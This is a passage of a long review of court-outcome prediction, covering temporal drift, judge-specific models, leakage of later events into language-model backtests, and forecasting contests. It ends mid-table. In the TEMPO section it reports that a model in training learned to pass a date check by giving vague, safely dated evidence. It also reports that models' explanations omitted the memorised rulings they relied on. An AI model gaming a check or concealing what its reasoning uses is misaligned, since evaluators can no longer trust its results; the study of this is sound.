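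New justices are harder to predict because they have no record on the Court. Katz and colleagues point out that a well-known earlier model, built for the 2002 term, worked only for the nine justices who sat together from 1994 to 2005. Their own model can make predictions for any bench. When a justice has no voting history, the model can still use data about the case and the lower court. The researchers mark missing values as missing or, in some cases, replace them with a historical average.

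They also rebuild the whole forest whenever a justice joins or leaves. In terms without such a change, they keep the old trees and add five new ones. But if a justice joins between terms, the rebuilt forest is still trained on none of that justice's votes. After the justice's first year on the Court, only the five new trees are trained on those votes, so the votes have little influence at first unless another change in membership causes a rebuild.

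The results are only a little better than always guessing the most common outcome of the previous ten terms:

| | Model | Ten-term baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes | 70.2% | 67.5% | 2.7 points |
| Justices' votes | 71.9% | 66.2% | 5.7 points |

Over two centuries, 2.7 points is about 760 extra correct predictions, or nearly four a term. With 80 decisions a term, as in recent years, it would be about two. The difference in votes may also be smaller than it looks, perhaps nearer four points, because Katz and colleagues report a recall of 0.70 over all votes in their detailed results, and this recall equals accuracy. The votes figure also treats "affirm" and "other", which includes recusals, as one class. When the model had to distinguish all three classes, it was right 64% of the time.

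Statistical tests indicate that the advantage is unlikely to be luck, and the baseline had some unfair help. Katz and colleagues based it on the previous ten terms because that length was close to the best over the whole period, which nobody could have known in 1816. Using more past data can make a forecast worse. A baseline that used all of the Court's history would do much worse on recent cases. It would still predict "affirm", because older affirmances outnumber recent reversals, and would take decades to switch.

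The model also benefits from using the time between oral argument and the decision, because the Court's fastest decisions are nearly always unanimous. Katz and colleagues explain that a user can update this number while waiting for the ruling. The historical test therefore seems to measure the accuracy of forecasts made just before the decision, when the full delay is known. A lawyer who wants a forecast when the Court agrees to hear the case would have less information.

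The model took several decades to catch up with the ten-term baseline and began to beat it consistently only in the late nineteenth century. Its advantage shrank after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005. Katz and colleagues found the Roberts Court less predictable than its immediate predecessors, but could not tell whether the Court had changed in some systematic way. Their test ends before any justice appointed since 2017 joined the Court.

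### Later cases in Strasbourg and Switzerland

In their 2020 study of the Strasbourg court, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling reached an average accuracy of about 75% when they mixed cases from different years. When they trained their model on earlier judgments and tested it on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, depending on the version of the test. Guessing would score 50%. Both results came from the text of finished judgments, so accuracy would probably be even lower for cases not yet decided.

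Some of that fall may come from having fewer training cases, since the model can learn only from past ones. Steging and colleagues kept the number of training cases equal and found almost no fall on Article 6 after 2000. Both results can be right, particularly if the Court's approach to fair trials has changed less than its approach to other rights.

Performance also changed little over a short period in tests on decisions of Switzerland's highest court. Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021), in *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, collected 85,000 decisions from 2000 to 2020 in German, French and Italian. They tuned their models on decisions from 2015 and 2016 and tested them on decisions from 2017 to 2020. Their German-language model had a macro-F1 of about 70 on the tuning years and 68.5 on the test years, and its score fell by only about two points within the test years. They caution that four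 years is very short. The share of successful German-language appeals also fell, from 24% in the training cases to 20% in the test cases.

### Ukrainian courts before and during the war

*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) measures drift over a much longer and more disrupted period. It uses 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions in three groups: 2008 to 2013, before the war; 2014 to 2021, after Russia annexed Crimea; and 2022 to 2026, during the full-scale invasion. The models had to predict whether the court granted a claim, granted part of it or dismissed it.

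Ovcharov trained four transformers on each of three periods and tested each model on all three. Two were the smaller and larger versions of XLM-R, a general multilingual model. The other two were the same sizes but had already been trained on a large collection of legal text. The test cases were the latest 10% of decisions in each period, so even a model tested on its own period had to predict cases later than those it was trained on.

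These are the macro-F1 scores for models trained on 2008–2013 decisions, with the score of a model trained on recent decisions for comparison:

| Model | Trained and tested on 2008–2013 | Trained on 2008–2013, tested on 2022–2026 | Trained and tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, smaller | 67.2 | 46.9 | 60.3 |
| XLM-R, larger | 68.2 | 41.0 | 59.1 |
| Legal XLM-R, smaller | 49.1 | 37.9 | 56.3 |
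| Legal XLM-R, larger | 54.2 | 42.0 | 56.2 |

Ovcharov measures the loss by comparing the first two columns, which gives losses of 11.2 to 27.2 points across the models. The larger general model fell to 41.0, while random guessing among three equally common outcomes would score about 33.

That comparison combines the effect of old training data with a difference in the test cases. The decisions from 2022 to 2026 are harder for the general models, which score lower on them even after training on the same period. The second and third columns use the same test cases and differ only in training period. There, training on old data lowers scores by 13.4 and 18.1 points for the general models, and by 18.4 and 14.2 points for the legal ones.

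This also changes Ovcharov's conclusion that legal pretraining reduces the loss over time while lowering scores. On the same 2022–2026 cases, the legal models lost about as much from outdated training as the general ones. Their loss looks small in Ovcharov's measure mainly because they did badly on the 2008–2013 cases.

Models trained on recent decisions did much better on old ones than models trained on old decisions did on recent ones. On the 2008–2013 cases, the smaller general model scored 69.3 after training on 2022–2026 decisions and 67.2 after training on decisions from the same period as the test cases. The larger general model scored 68.6 and 68.2. The smaller legal model also did better after training on recent decisions, but the larger legal model lost 3.6 points. Unlike Ovcharov's measure of the forward loss, these comparisons use the same test cases, so they are good evidence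 that drift in this collection is worse when models are applied to later cases than to earlier ones.

Ovcharov's explanation is that legal language is additive. Parliament keeps adding statutes and rarely repeals old ones fully, so recent decisions refer to both old and new law, while old decisions refer only to the old. This is plausible. In the smaller general model, the score for dismissals fell by 21.8 points, more than for the other two outcomes, as one would expect if martial law created new grounds for dismissing claims. Ovcharov also mentions charges of collaboration, but these can explain little here because the collection covers civil and commercial cases, not criminal ones.

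The size of the loss is less certain than the direction, partly because the models read the facts section of finished judgments and may be using wording there that hints at the outcome. If courts changed that wording, a model would lose accuracy even if the law were no harder to predict. Ovcharov's explanation for another result makes this more likely. A simple model that counts words, giving more weight to distinctive ones, beat every neural model within every period. For 2008–2013 it scored 86.5, while the best neural model scored about 68. Ovcharov suggests that the simple model picks up signals such as "explicit outcome phrases" from the full text, while the neural models read only the first 512 word fragments, with a Ukrainian legal term taking up three to five of them.

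The word-count model also got worse over time, losing 27.9 points in an earlier study by Ovcharov. If the two studies measured this in the same way, it would still score about 59 on the 2022–2026 decisions after training only on 2008–2013. That is better than any of the neural models with the same outdated training, and close to the neural models trained on the period they were tested on. Ovcharov concludes that when a model was trained matters more than which model is used, but that comparison excludes the word-count model, which outscores the neural models by about as much as they lose over time.

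The mix of outcomes is also artificial. The later two periods each have exactly 50,000 decisions of each kind, and the earliest has 50,000 granted claims, 50,000 partly granted and 28,000 dismissed. Balancing the classes makes the periods easier to compare, but it means the study cannot measure changes in how often claims succeed. The scores also do not measure how often a model would be right on the real mix of cases in Ukrainian courts.

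Two of the study's tables give different scores for what should be the same experiment. For 2008–2013, the smaller general model scores 64.4 on its own period in one table and 67.2 in the other, and other scores differ by up to about three points. Both tables show averages of three training runs. Differences of that size cannot explain a loss of 13 points or more, but they make the decimals and small gaps between models unreliable.

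Ovcharov presents the study as a response to earlier benchmarks that split their cases at random, but wrongly includes LexGLUE and the Swiss dataset among them. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) splits six of its seven datasets by date, and the seventh has no dates. Its Strasbourg training cases run from 2001 to 2016 and its test cases from 2017 to 2019. The Swiss dataset is also split by date, as described above, and *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* says that its own split by date follows earlier work. The criticism is fair for CAIL2018, the Chinese collection, and for the 2016 Strasbourg study by Aletras and colleagues.

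A single chronological split gives a score on later cases, but without a comparable score on cases from the training period, it doesn't show how much accuracy drops over time. Ovcharov's grid of training and test periods provides that comparison.

### How much depends on the individual judge

If outcomes depend heavily on who is judging, a change of judge is a serious problem for a model, and modelling each judge separately might work better than modelling the court as a whole. *The Judge Variable*, Guillaume Zambrano's 2025 study of French appeal courts, tests this on 18,937 rulings about which parent a child should live with after a separation. French law lists factors for judges to consider without saying how to weigh them, so judges have a lot of discretion. They placed children with the mother in 67% of the rulings, with the father in 22%, and with both in 10%.

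Zambrano used a language model, Llama 3.3, to turn each judgment into a list of features, such as what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted and whether the parents lived near the school. He then trained a separate model for each of the 13 presiding judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on the 11,975 rulings by everyone else. He ran the random forest version twice, changing how he balanced the three outcomes in training:

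| Macro-F1 on held-out rulings | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 78.7 | 82.3 |
| Weakest single-judge model | 76.2 | 80.6 |
| Strongest single-judge model | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Single-judge models that beat the general one | 9 of 13 | 11 of 13 |

Zambrano reports a best score of 92.85 across all the types of model he tried. Most of his single-judge models beat the general model, although they had far fewer cases to learn from, which suggests that judges have habits a model can learn. A few did not, so his conclusion that single-judge models are consistently better is too strong. The rankings were also unstable. The judge with the weakest model in run 1 had the third strongest in run 2, on the same number of test rulings.

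Small test sets explain much of this. The strongest model was tested on only 63 rulings, including seven in which the child lived with both parents, and one more mistake on those seven would noticeably change the macro-F1. The general model was also tested on different cases, decided by other judges. A single-judge model may therefore score higher because its judge had easier cases or was more consistent, not because it learned something particular to that judge.

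Zambrano also tested each model on every other judge's cases, and the patterns did not transfer. This is better evidence of differences between judges, but most of the 13 judges sat in only one city, so some apparent personal habits may be local court practice. The features also come from finished judgments, so a feature such as "parental fitness" may reflect the judge's own conclusion, unlike a child's wishes, which exist before the ruling.

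*The Judge Variable* reports that in the 2020 Strasbourg study, a model given only the judges' surnames was right 65% of the time. The surnames may predict outcomes for reasons other than the judges' views. The judge elected for the country accused of the violation normally sits on the case, so the surnames partly reveal that country, and some countries lose much more often than others. The surnames also show roughly when the Court decided the case. Judges now serve a single nine-year term, so most of the surnames a model has learned will be useless within a decade.

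*Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (Mahari and Lera, 2024) uses a better way to separate a judge's influence from differences between cases. US district courts assign cases to judges at random, which Mahari and Lera confirmed by looking for unusual concentrations of case types. They studied 112,312 civil cases and 2,394 judges. If judges get similar cases, lasting differences between their decisions are more likely to come from the judges themselves.

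Plaintiffs won about 25% of the cases. For nearly 40% of judges, the plaintiffs' win rate differed significantly from this average, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Mahari and Lera acknowledge that some of the excess comes from differences between regions and decades. They therefore trained models that also included the date and the region, and tested them on sets in which plaintiffs won half the cases. Accuracy was between 56% and 65%, depending on the type of case, and the plaintiffs' past win rate before the judge was consistently among the most useful features. In torts, civil rights cases and prisoners' petitions, accuracy was above 70% on the model's most confident forecasts.

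They also used the precedents each judge cited in the first 10% of their cases to predict the outcomes of the rest. Accuracy was above 65% for the most confident forecasts, and for 6–8% of judges the citations were a significant predictor across all their decisions. So knowing the judge helps somewhat in predicting ordinary civil cases, but for most judges it is not nearly enough.

Knowing the judge does not help much when the judge is new. The method needs data from the first tenth of a judge's career before it can make predictions. That is about five cases for the average judge in this dataset, but a forecaster cannot know in advance when that tenth will end. In Zambrano's data, the busiest judges took about three years to reach 300 rulings. A US Supreme Court justice, who votes in 70 to 90 cases a term, would need about four terms. Zambrano's 13 judges decided 37% of the rulings, so the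 other 63% came from judges with too little data to train a model.

Judge-specific models also face a legal obstacle in France, where reusing judges' names to analyse or predict their professional behaviour has been a crime since 2019, punishable by up to five years in prison. Zambrano complied by replacing the names with random words from a French dictionary and keeping them apart from the outcomes.

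### Retraining and the wait for new cases

The usual response to these problems is that developers can retrain their models, and Ovcharov's experiments give this some support. He trained a model on decisions from 2008–2013, then continued training it on those from 2014–2021 and finally on those from 2022–2026. Continued training risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it adapts to new examples.

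When trained on the periods in chronological order, the general models improved on recent decisions without getting worse on old ones. The larger model's score rose from 41.6 to 60.6 on the 2022–2026 decisions and from 70.1 to 71.9 on those from 2008–2013. The smaller one gained 16.5 points on the recent decisions and 6.2 on the old ones. Training in reverse order lowered the models' scores on the 2022–2026 decisions by 12 to 14 points. These results come from two training runs in chronological order and one in reverse, but the differences are large.

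After retraining, the models performed about as well on recent decisions as models trained only on recent decisions, which had scored 60.3 and 59.1. Retraining therefore removed the loss in performance caused by outdated training data, but wartime decisions remained harder to classify than older ones. It also used 120,000 decisions from 2022 to 2026, which were not available in the spring of 2022, when lawyers most needed to know how courts would treat claims under martial law. Ovcharov does not report how quickly the scores improved as new decisions arrived, so it is unclear whether a few hundred would have been enough or tens of thousands were needed.

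The wait is shortest in courts that decide many similar cases. Ukraine's public register has more than 100 million documents from all its courts since 2006, so a model for routine civil claims could probably catch up within months. The wait is much longer for a court with 80 cases a term. Katz and colleagues retrain their model every year, but after a precedent is overruled they may have only one or two cases under the new rule by the next October. Santosh and colleagues suggest detecting overruled precedents and making the model forget them. This would stop a model from repeating the old rule but would not teach it the new one, and it can work only after the court has overruled the precedent.

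A new court has no past decisions to train a model on. The Unified Patent Court was in this position when it opened in June 2023 to hear patent disputes for a group of EU countries. A developer could start with decisions from other courts, but Ovcharov's experiments suggest that these are useful for initial training and a poor substitute for a court's own decisions. A model trained only on the Swiss dataset scored about 33 to 36 on Ukrainian decisions with two possible outcomes, which is worse than guessing. But a model trained on the Swiss decisions first and then on Ukrainian ones from 2008–2013 did 3 to 10 points better than one trained only on the Ukrainian decisions. The results might be better for patent courts that apply similar rules, since they should have more in common than Swiss and Ukrainian courts.

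The extra training on Swiss decisions did not reduce drift. The model lost 21.3 points between 2008–2013 and 2022–2026, compared with 20.3 without that training. Ovcharov takes this to mean that drift comes from how legal language develops everywhere. The experiment cannot show that, because it measured drift only in Ukraine, and the Swiss results changed much less over a shorter and calmer period.

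Hand-written rules like those in Collenette and colleagues' tree avoid the wait only where the law leaves judges little discretion. Nobody could have used such rules in 2022 to predict how strictly Ukrainian courts would apply a new ground for dismissal.

Retraining also leaves a delay, however many cases a court decides. Someone deciding whether to sue needs to predict a ruling that may be several years away. A newly retrained model has learned only from past decisions, and the newest of those may concern events from years ago. Katz and colleagues' yearly retraining is a fair test for predicting cases the Court will decide within months, but too easy a test of predictions for someone filing a claim. Developers could allow for this by leaving a gap between the training and test cases as long as a typical lawsuit.

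## Testing language models on cases already decided

A chronological split works only if researchers control what the model trains on. They rarely control a large language model's training data, because its developer has already trained it on a vast collection of text running up to a recent date. If a court ruled in 2018, that text may include the judgment, news reports about it and later judgments that cite it. In a backtest, the model may then reproduce the answer instead of predicting it. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* warns of this risk with published tribunal decisions and calls for tests of whether a model has already seen the test cases.

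### Telling a model to ignore later events

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to "use only information from before January 2023", for example. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this kind of instruction on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest resolved after the latest. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups.

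They measured performance with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The models did much better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap.

The newer questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues tested the models on questions settled in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek did slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21), so its advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from its training data.

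Reading a model's explanation does not reliably reveal the problem. When Li and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, about 98% of the explanations did not mention later events, but the gap remained. It was larger for models trained specifically to reason (0.097) than for the others (0.067). The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, the problem is more likely to affect a famous constitutional ruling than a routine benefits appeal.

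Letting the model search the web adds another source of leakage. Researchers can restrict the search to pages published before the forecast date, but websites edit old pages and often give wrong dates. *OracleProto* (2026) reports an audit in which 137 of 10,000 search results (1.37%) stated a fact from after the cutoff despite having passed a date filter. Even a small share can ruin a backtest, because a single page announcing the ruling gives the model the answer.

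### Scoring the late claims

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measures how much a model's prediction depends on information made public after the prediction's cutoff date. The model lists the facts it relies on, with the date each became public, then gives its reasoning and a prediction.

Another language model sorts these claims into nine categories. Definitions and stable facts, such as the number of Supreme Court justices, count as safe. A claim that states the outcome or one of its consequences always counts as leaked. Other claims count as leaked if they became public after the forecast date. The checking model judges whether each stated date is plausible, and a web search settles the doubtful ones. The dates need checking because models often give ones that are too early. In a question about whether regulators would punish Elon Musk for a tweet, with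 a forecast date of 1 September 2018, the model dated facts about his settlement to late August, but the search showed that they became public on 29 September.

Zhang and colleagues then measure each claim's influence with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors. They rerun the model with different subsets of the claims and average how much adding each claim changes the prediction. Suppose claim A alone moves the prediction by 0.30, claim B alone moves it by 0.20, and the two together move it by 0.40. A adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. B adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes after A, so its value is 0.15.

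The leakage score, which they call Shapley-DCLR (decision-critical leakage rate), is the leaked claims' share of the total influence:

leakage score = sum of |Shapley value| over leaked claims ÷ sum of |Shapley value| over all claims

If only A is leaked, the score is 0.25 ÷ 0.40, or 62.5%. The absolute value bars mean that a claim's influence counts whichever way it pushes the prediction.

To check the leakage score, Zhang and colleagues used 827 questions resolved after the training data of all three models ended. Without search, the models scored 0.2% to 0.6%, so the method rarely finds leakage where there should be none. With date-filtered search, the scores rose to 17% to 19%, and that leakage must have come from the search results.

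### Hargress v. SSA

Joyce Hargress said that diabetes, tiredness and anxiety left her unable to work. An administrative law judge at the Social Security Administration found that she could do unskilled work sitting down, and the agency denied her disability benefits. She appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which unanimously upheld the denial on 27 February 2018.

Zhang and colleagues used four methods to have the language model Qwen3.5-35B predict the result as of 29 December 2017. The fourth is their own system, TimeSPEC, which searches, checks each claim and bases the final prediction only on claims that pass.

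| Method | Leaked claims | Leakage score | Predicted chance that Hargress wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later events | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Instruction, then checking and rewriting | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.15 |
| Instruction and date-filtered search | 3 of 4 | 78.8% | 0.00 |
| TimeSPEC | None | 0% | 0.15 |

When the model had only the instruction, all five of its claims were about the Eleventh Circuit's decision, including that the court had upheld the denial and rejected Hargress's arguments. Its prediction of 0.00 therefore rested entirely on the ruling it was supposed to predict. After the check removed those claims, the model cited the court's usual deference to administrative law judges and the case's earlier history, and predicted 0.15, a forecast a lawyer could have made in December 2017.

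Zhang and colleagues report legal performance as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.75. An ordinary backtest would give the leaked prediction a higher score (1) than the cleaned one (0.9775).

The model dated the ruling 11 January 2018, more than six weeks too early. It may have misremembered a ruling from its training data or invented a likely one, and the leakage score would be 100% in both cases. The first is more likely, because the model seldom invents later events when it cannot know the outcome. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found that it cited no late facts when predicting 90 appeals decided around or after the end of its training data.

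The five claims had equal Shapley values of 0.2, which is odd because one gave only the date of the decision. In the reruns, the model was given the name of the case along with the claims, so it could have used its memory of the ruling whichever claims it saw. The same problem affects the 0.15. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, their system blocks leaked information but does not remove it from the model. The model that had just cited the ruling also chose the replacement claims and how to weight them.

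### Legal cases compared with salaries and shares

Hargress's case was unusual. Zhang and colleagues compared 100 legal cases with 137 predictions of basketball players' salaries and 100 rankings of companies by share returns in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Legal cases had the lowest average leakage score with every method:

| Method | Legal cases | Salaries | Shares | Legal performance |
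|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 11.7% | 58.5% | 26.0% | 0.815 |
| Instruction and checking | 5.6% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 0.813 |
| Date-filtered search | 32.5% | 61.7% | 73.3% | 0.835 |
| TimeSPEC | 5.9% | 12.8% | 12.2% | 0.818 |

Their explanation is that courts rely mostly on statutes and precedents that are public long before the decision, so a model needs little later information. The results fit this, since checking halved the leakage score and lowered performance by only 0.002. But performance would also have barely changed if the model were still using memorized information while citing facts that were public before the decision, as the models in Li and colleagues' experiments seem to have done.

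Some cases were also badly contaminated, which the averages obscure. The most influential claim was leaked in 17 of the 100 legal cases with the instruction alone and in 41 with date-filtered search. The paper describes all 100 as US Supreme Court cases, but its worked example comes from the Eleventh Circuit, so it is unclear how far the results apply to particular courts.

### Training a model to respect a date

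TimeSPEC has to check every prediction, which takes several model calls and about ten searches. Zhang and Stadie instead tried to train models to avoid late information on their own. In their method, TEMPO, the model writes 12 answers to each training question, and another model checks the dates of the claims. Training rewards accurate predictions only when none of the 12 answers contains a late claim. Otherwise, it rewards answers only for having fewer late claims, with a reward of 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two.

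Within 50 training steps, an early version had learned to satisfy the date check without improving, by producing vague evidence with safe dates. Zhang and Stadie added rewards for citing the evidence in the reasoning, giving enough of it, and explaining the prediction at reasonable length.

They trained two Qwen models on 894 US Supreme Court and federal appeals court cases and tested them on 100 others. Leakage here is the unweighted share of claims that are late, so it is not comparable with the Shapley-weighted figures above. Performance is again 1 minus the Brier score.

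| Method | Qwen3-30B: leakage | Qwen3-30B: performance | Qwen3.5-35B: leakage | Qwen3.5-35B: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.2% | 0.757 | 2.1% | 0.675 |
| Date-filtered search | 3.2% | 0.875 | 4.0% | 0.890 |
| TimeSPEC | 0.1% | 0.824 | 0.8% | 0.811 |
| TEMPO | 0.7% | 0.804 | 0.6% | 0.741 |
| Instruction only, 90 newer appeals | 0.0% | 0.707 | 0.0% | 0.647 |

TEMPO reduced leakage and improved performance compared with the instruction alone, but its gains on legal cases are uncertain. On the separate cases Zhang and Stadie used to monitor training, performance barely changed (0.728 to 0.740 for one model and 0.765 to 0.746 for the other), and leakage rose slightly. The clearest benefit was in share rankings, where one model's late claims fell from 12.7% to 2.4%.

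Scores were higher on the 100 test cases than on the newer appeals, and Zhang and Stadie take this as confirmation that TEMPO makes genuine predictions. The comparison is weak because the newer appeals include no Supreme Court cases and only the untrained models predicted them, so nobody knows how the trained models would do on new cases. On the newer appeals, the untrained models scored below the 0.75 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. They may still have picked the winner more often than not, because the Brier score heavily penalises confident mistakes.

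The date check also misses some leaks. In *Luther v. Berryhill*, Carol Luther appealed against a denial of disability benefits and won in the Ninth Circuit. With the instruction alone, the model gave her a 30% chance of winning. It cited a loss in a Minnesota court, an Eighth Circuit decision upholding it and a petition to the Supreme Court, all dated after the cut-off of 4 June 2018. Zhang and Stadie treat these events as leaked knowledge, but the model probably invented them, because they do not fit a case that the Ninth Circuit decided. With search, the model cited the Ninth Circuit's reversal, the outcome it was supposed to predict, and the check passed this claim because it was dated April 2018.

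The check could have failed to flag the claim even with the correct date. Zhang and Stadie set each case's cut-off to the day its result became public and count only later information as leaked, so same-day news of the ruling is allowed. This may help explain why search raised performance to 0.875 and 0.890 while measured leakage stayed at 3% to 4%. The facts of the appeals cases also came from the courts' opinions, so their wording may have been shaped by the result and revealed information about it.

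### Recall tests and other safeguards

A recall test checks what a model has retained about a case by withholding the information it would need to work out the answer. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used CaseHOLD, a dataset in which a model is given a passage from a US court opinion and chooses which of five statements describes the ruling in a case the passage cites. With the full passage, the best models were right 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Demir then gave the models only the citation, and in two other versions disguised the names and citations or removed the citation of the case being tested. Demir concludes that the models learned much of the case law in training but do not depend on recalling it.

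Demir's test covers what earlier cases stand for rather than the outcomes of new cases. Courts cite these earlier cases often, so they probably appear many times in models' training data. Researchers could run a similar test for outcomes by giving a model only the name of a case and dropping the case if the model gives the correct result. With two possible outcomes, a guess is often right, so they would also need to ask for details such as the date or the judges' votes. Even if a model can't give these answers, its training data may have included information about the ruling that affects its prediction. Dropping the cases it answers correctly would also leave a sample of obscure ones.

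Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025), in *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases*, gave models the text of 8,419 decisions and had them sort the cases by topic, such as civil rights or taxation, rather than by outcome. With 15 topics, a DeepSeek model was 82.4% accurate, compared with 79.3% for the best older model, Legal-BERT. With 279 topics, Legal-BERT was slightly ahead, at 62.4% to 62.0%. DeepSeek read up to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of each decision and Legal-BERT read 512, which could explain DeepSeek's lead on the broad topics without any memorisation. Despite the paper's title, the study does not show whether the models remembered the decisions, because it included no recall test and no cases decided after the models' training.

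Another safeguard is to remove names, dates and citations from the facts. This makes it harder for a model to recall a case, but unusual facts can still identify it. The Strasbourg case about religious parents who caned their children, for example, would be recognisable without the family's name. Removing more detail reduces this risk but takes away facts that a court would consider.

A model cannot recall the ruling in an invented case, because none exists. Researchers can also change the facts of a real case, as in the altered war-crimes appeal described later, though the model may still recognise the original. These experiments can show whether a model responds sensibly to a change in the facts, but not how accurately it predicts court decisions, because no court has decided the invented or altered cases.

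Developers can also train a model only on text from before a chosen date. If the texts are dated correctly, this removes later information instead of blocking it. But each new date requires another model, and the results would not show how accurate a commercial model is.

The strongest safeguard is to use rulings made after the model's training data ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that this data can run up to a few months past the developer's stated cut-off date. It recommends the model's release date as a safer limit, unless the developer later adds new information to the model's standing instructions. Zhang and Stadie left little margin, since their newer appeals date from 25 February to 6 March 2026 and they put the end of Qwen3.5's training data at about February 2026.

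Testing a model only on rulings issued after its release leaves few cases. With 90 rulings, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Researchers also have to collect new rulings for each new model, because its training data may include the old ones. In *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a set of legal tests built from court registries, only two models had published training cut-offs early enough to guarantee that all the 2025 decisions were new to them. The models were no more accurate on decisions they could have seen than on newer ones, which suggests that memorisation had little effect on those tests but does not rule it out.

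## Forecasts compared with later decisions

A forecast published before the ruling avoids most of the problems with backtests, because there is no result yet to leak. It also prevents a researcher from trying many versions of a model on a past term's results and reporting the best one, which chronological splits still allow. If 20 independent forecasters each have a true accuracy of 73% and predict the same 56 cases, the best of them will typically score about 84% by luck.

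The tests below differ in how well they protect against hindsight. Recorded forecasts, which the forecaster lodged or published before the ruling, are the best protected. An after-cut-off forecast comes from a model whose training ended before the ruling, although the researcher may have run it later. In a held-out test, the researcher knows the results but keeps them out of the training data. A recorded forecast can still be poor evidence if the forecaster picks easy cases, publishes only a few forecasts or waits until the day before the ruling.

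### The 2002 contest

The best-known early test with recorded forecasts covered the US Supreme Court's October 2002 term, which ended the following summer. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes how Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn compared a statistical model's forecasts with those of legal experts. The model used only six facts: the court the case came from, the issue, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner made a constitutional claim. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers. Each gave forecasts only in their own field, before oral argument, so they had roughly the same information as the model.

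The model and the experts both predicted 67% to 68% of the justices' votes correctly, but the model predicted 75% of the case outcomes and the experts only 59%. The average expert would have done better by always guessing "reverse", which is right about 63% of the time in a typical term.

Individual experts were right 59% of the time on average, while the majority vote of the experts on each case was right 66% of the time. The lower figure is relevant to a client who consults one lawyer, and the higher one to a client who consults a panel. In a term of about 70 cases, the model predicted about six more cases correctly than the majority vote did.

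The model's advantage has not lasted. Stiglitz refitted it to recent cases and tested it on the October 2024 term, where it was right in 72% of cases, compared with 73% for always guessing "reverse". He had to simplify the model, which may have reduced its accuracy, but a version closer to the original design did slightly worse, at 70%.

### The FantasySCOTUS crowd

In 2009, the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, a game in which people predict how each justice will vote. In *Justice Alito* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he recalls soon seeing its potential as a prediction market. *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) used more than 600,000 predictions from over 7,000 participants and reported that the crowd got 80.8% of cases right.

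That figure is a mixture of two kinds of evidence. The players made their predictions before the rulings, but the 80.8% comes from simulations run afterwards, in which Katz and colleagues applied rules for combining the predictions to later cases. The site's annual results are simpler. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS* and a post the following year report the crowd's accuracy over four terms:

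| Term | Cases the crowd got right |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 81% |
| 2022 | 75% |
| 2023 | 83% |
| 2024 | 76% |

The crowd's accuracy changed by six to eight points from one term to the next, so a forecaster who beats it by six points in a single term may not be better.

FantasySCOTUS lets players predict until the Court releases its decision, so they can first listen to the oral argument, read the commentary and notice how long the justices are taking. The crowd's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a lawyer could have predicted the outcome when the Court agreed to hear the case.

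Blackman writes that the best players get up to 85% of cases right. With thousands of players, some will reach that figure in any one term through luck. Brady Kelly's wins in both the 2022 and 2023 terms are better evidence of skill, because the same person would rarely win twice by luck. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), players get ten points for each correct vote, and Muzyka, the next winner, scored 4,840 out of a possible 4,950. That would mean he got 98% of the votes right, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 85% for cases. The scoring may have a feature that the post leaves out.

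### A model trained on fifteen years of argument

Stiglitz further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on the 2010 to 2023 terms and kept the 2024 term for testing. Together, these terms include about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes. For each case he collected the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the oral argument transcript, then used other language models to extract features such as the legal stakes and how often each justice questioned each side. He left out press commentary and the date of the decision, so the forecast is fixed when oral argument ends.

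The model gives a probability that each justice will vote to reverse. Stiglitz turns these nine probabilities into one for the case by simulating the vote 10,000 times and counting how often at least five justices reverse. The simulation has to allow for justices who tend to vote together. If nine justices each have a 60% chance of reversing, the Court will reverse 73% of the time if they vote independently but only 60% of the time if they always vote together. Stiglitz estimates how strongly the justices' votes are correlated from separate validation data.

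These are the results for the October 2024 term:

| Forecaster | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
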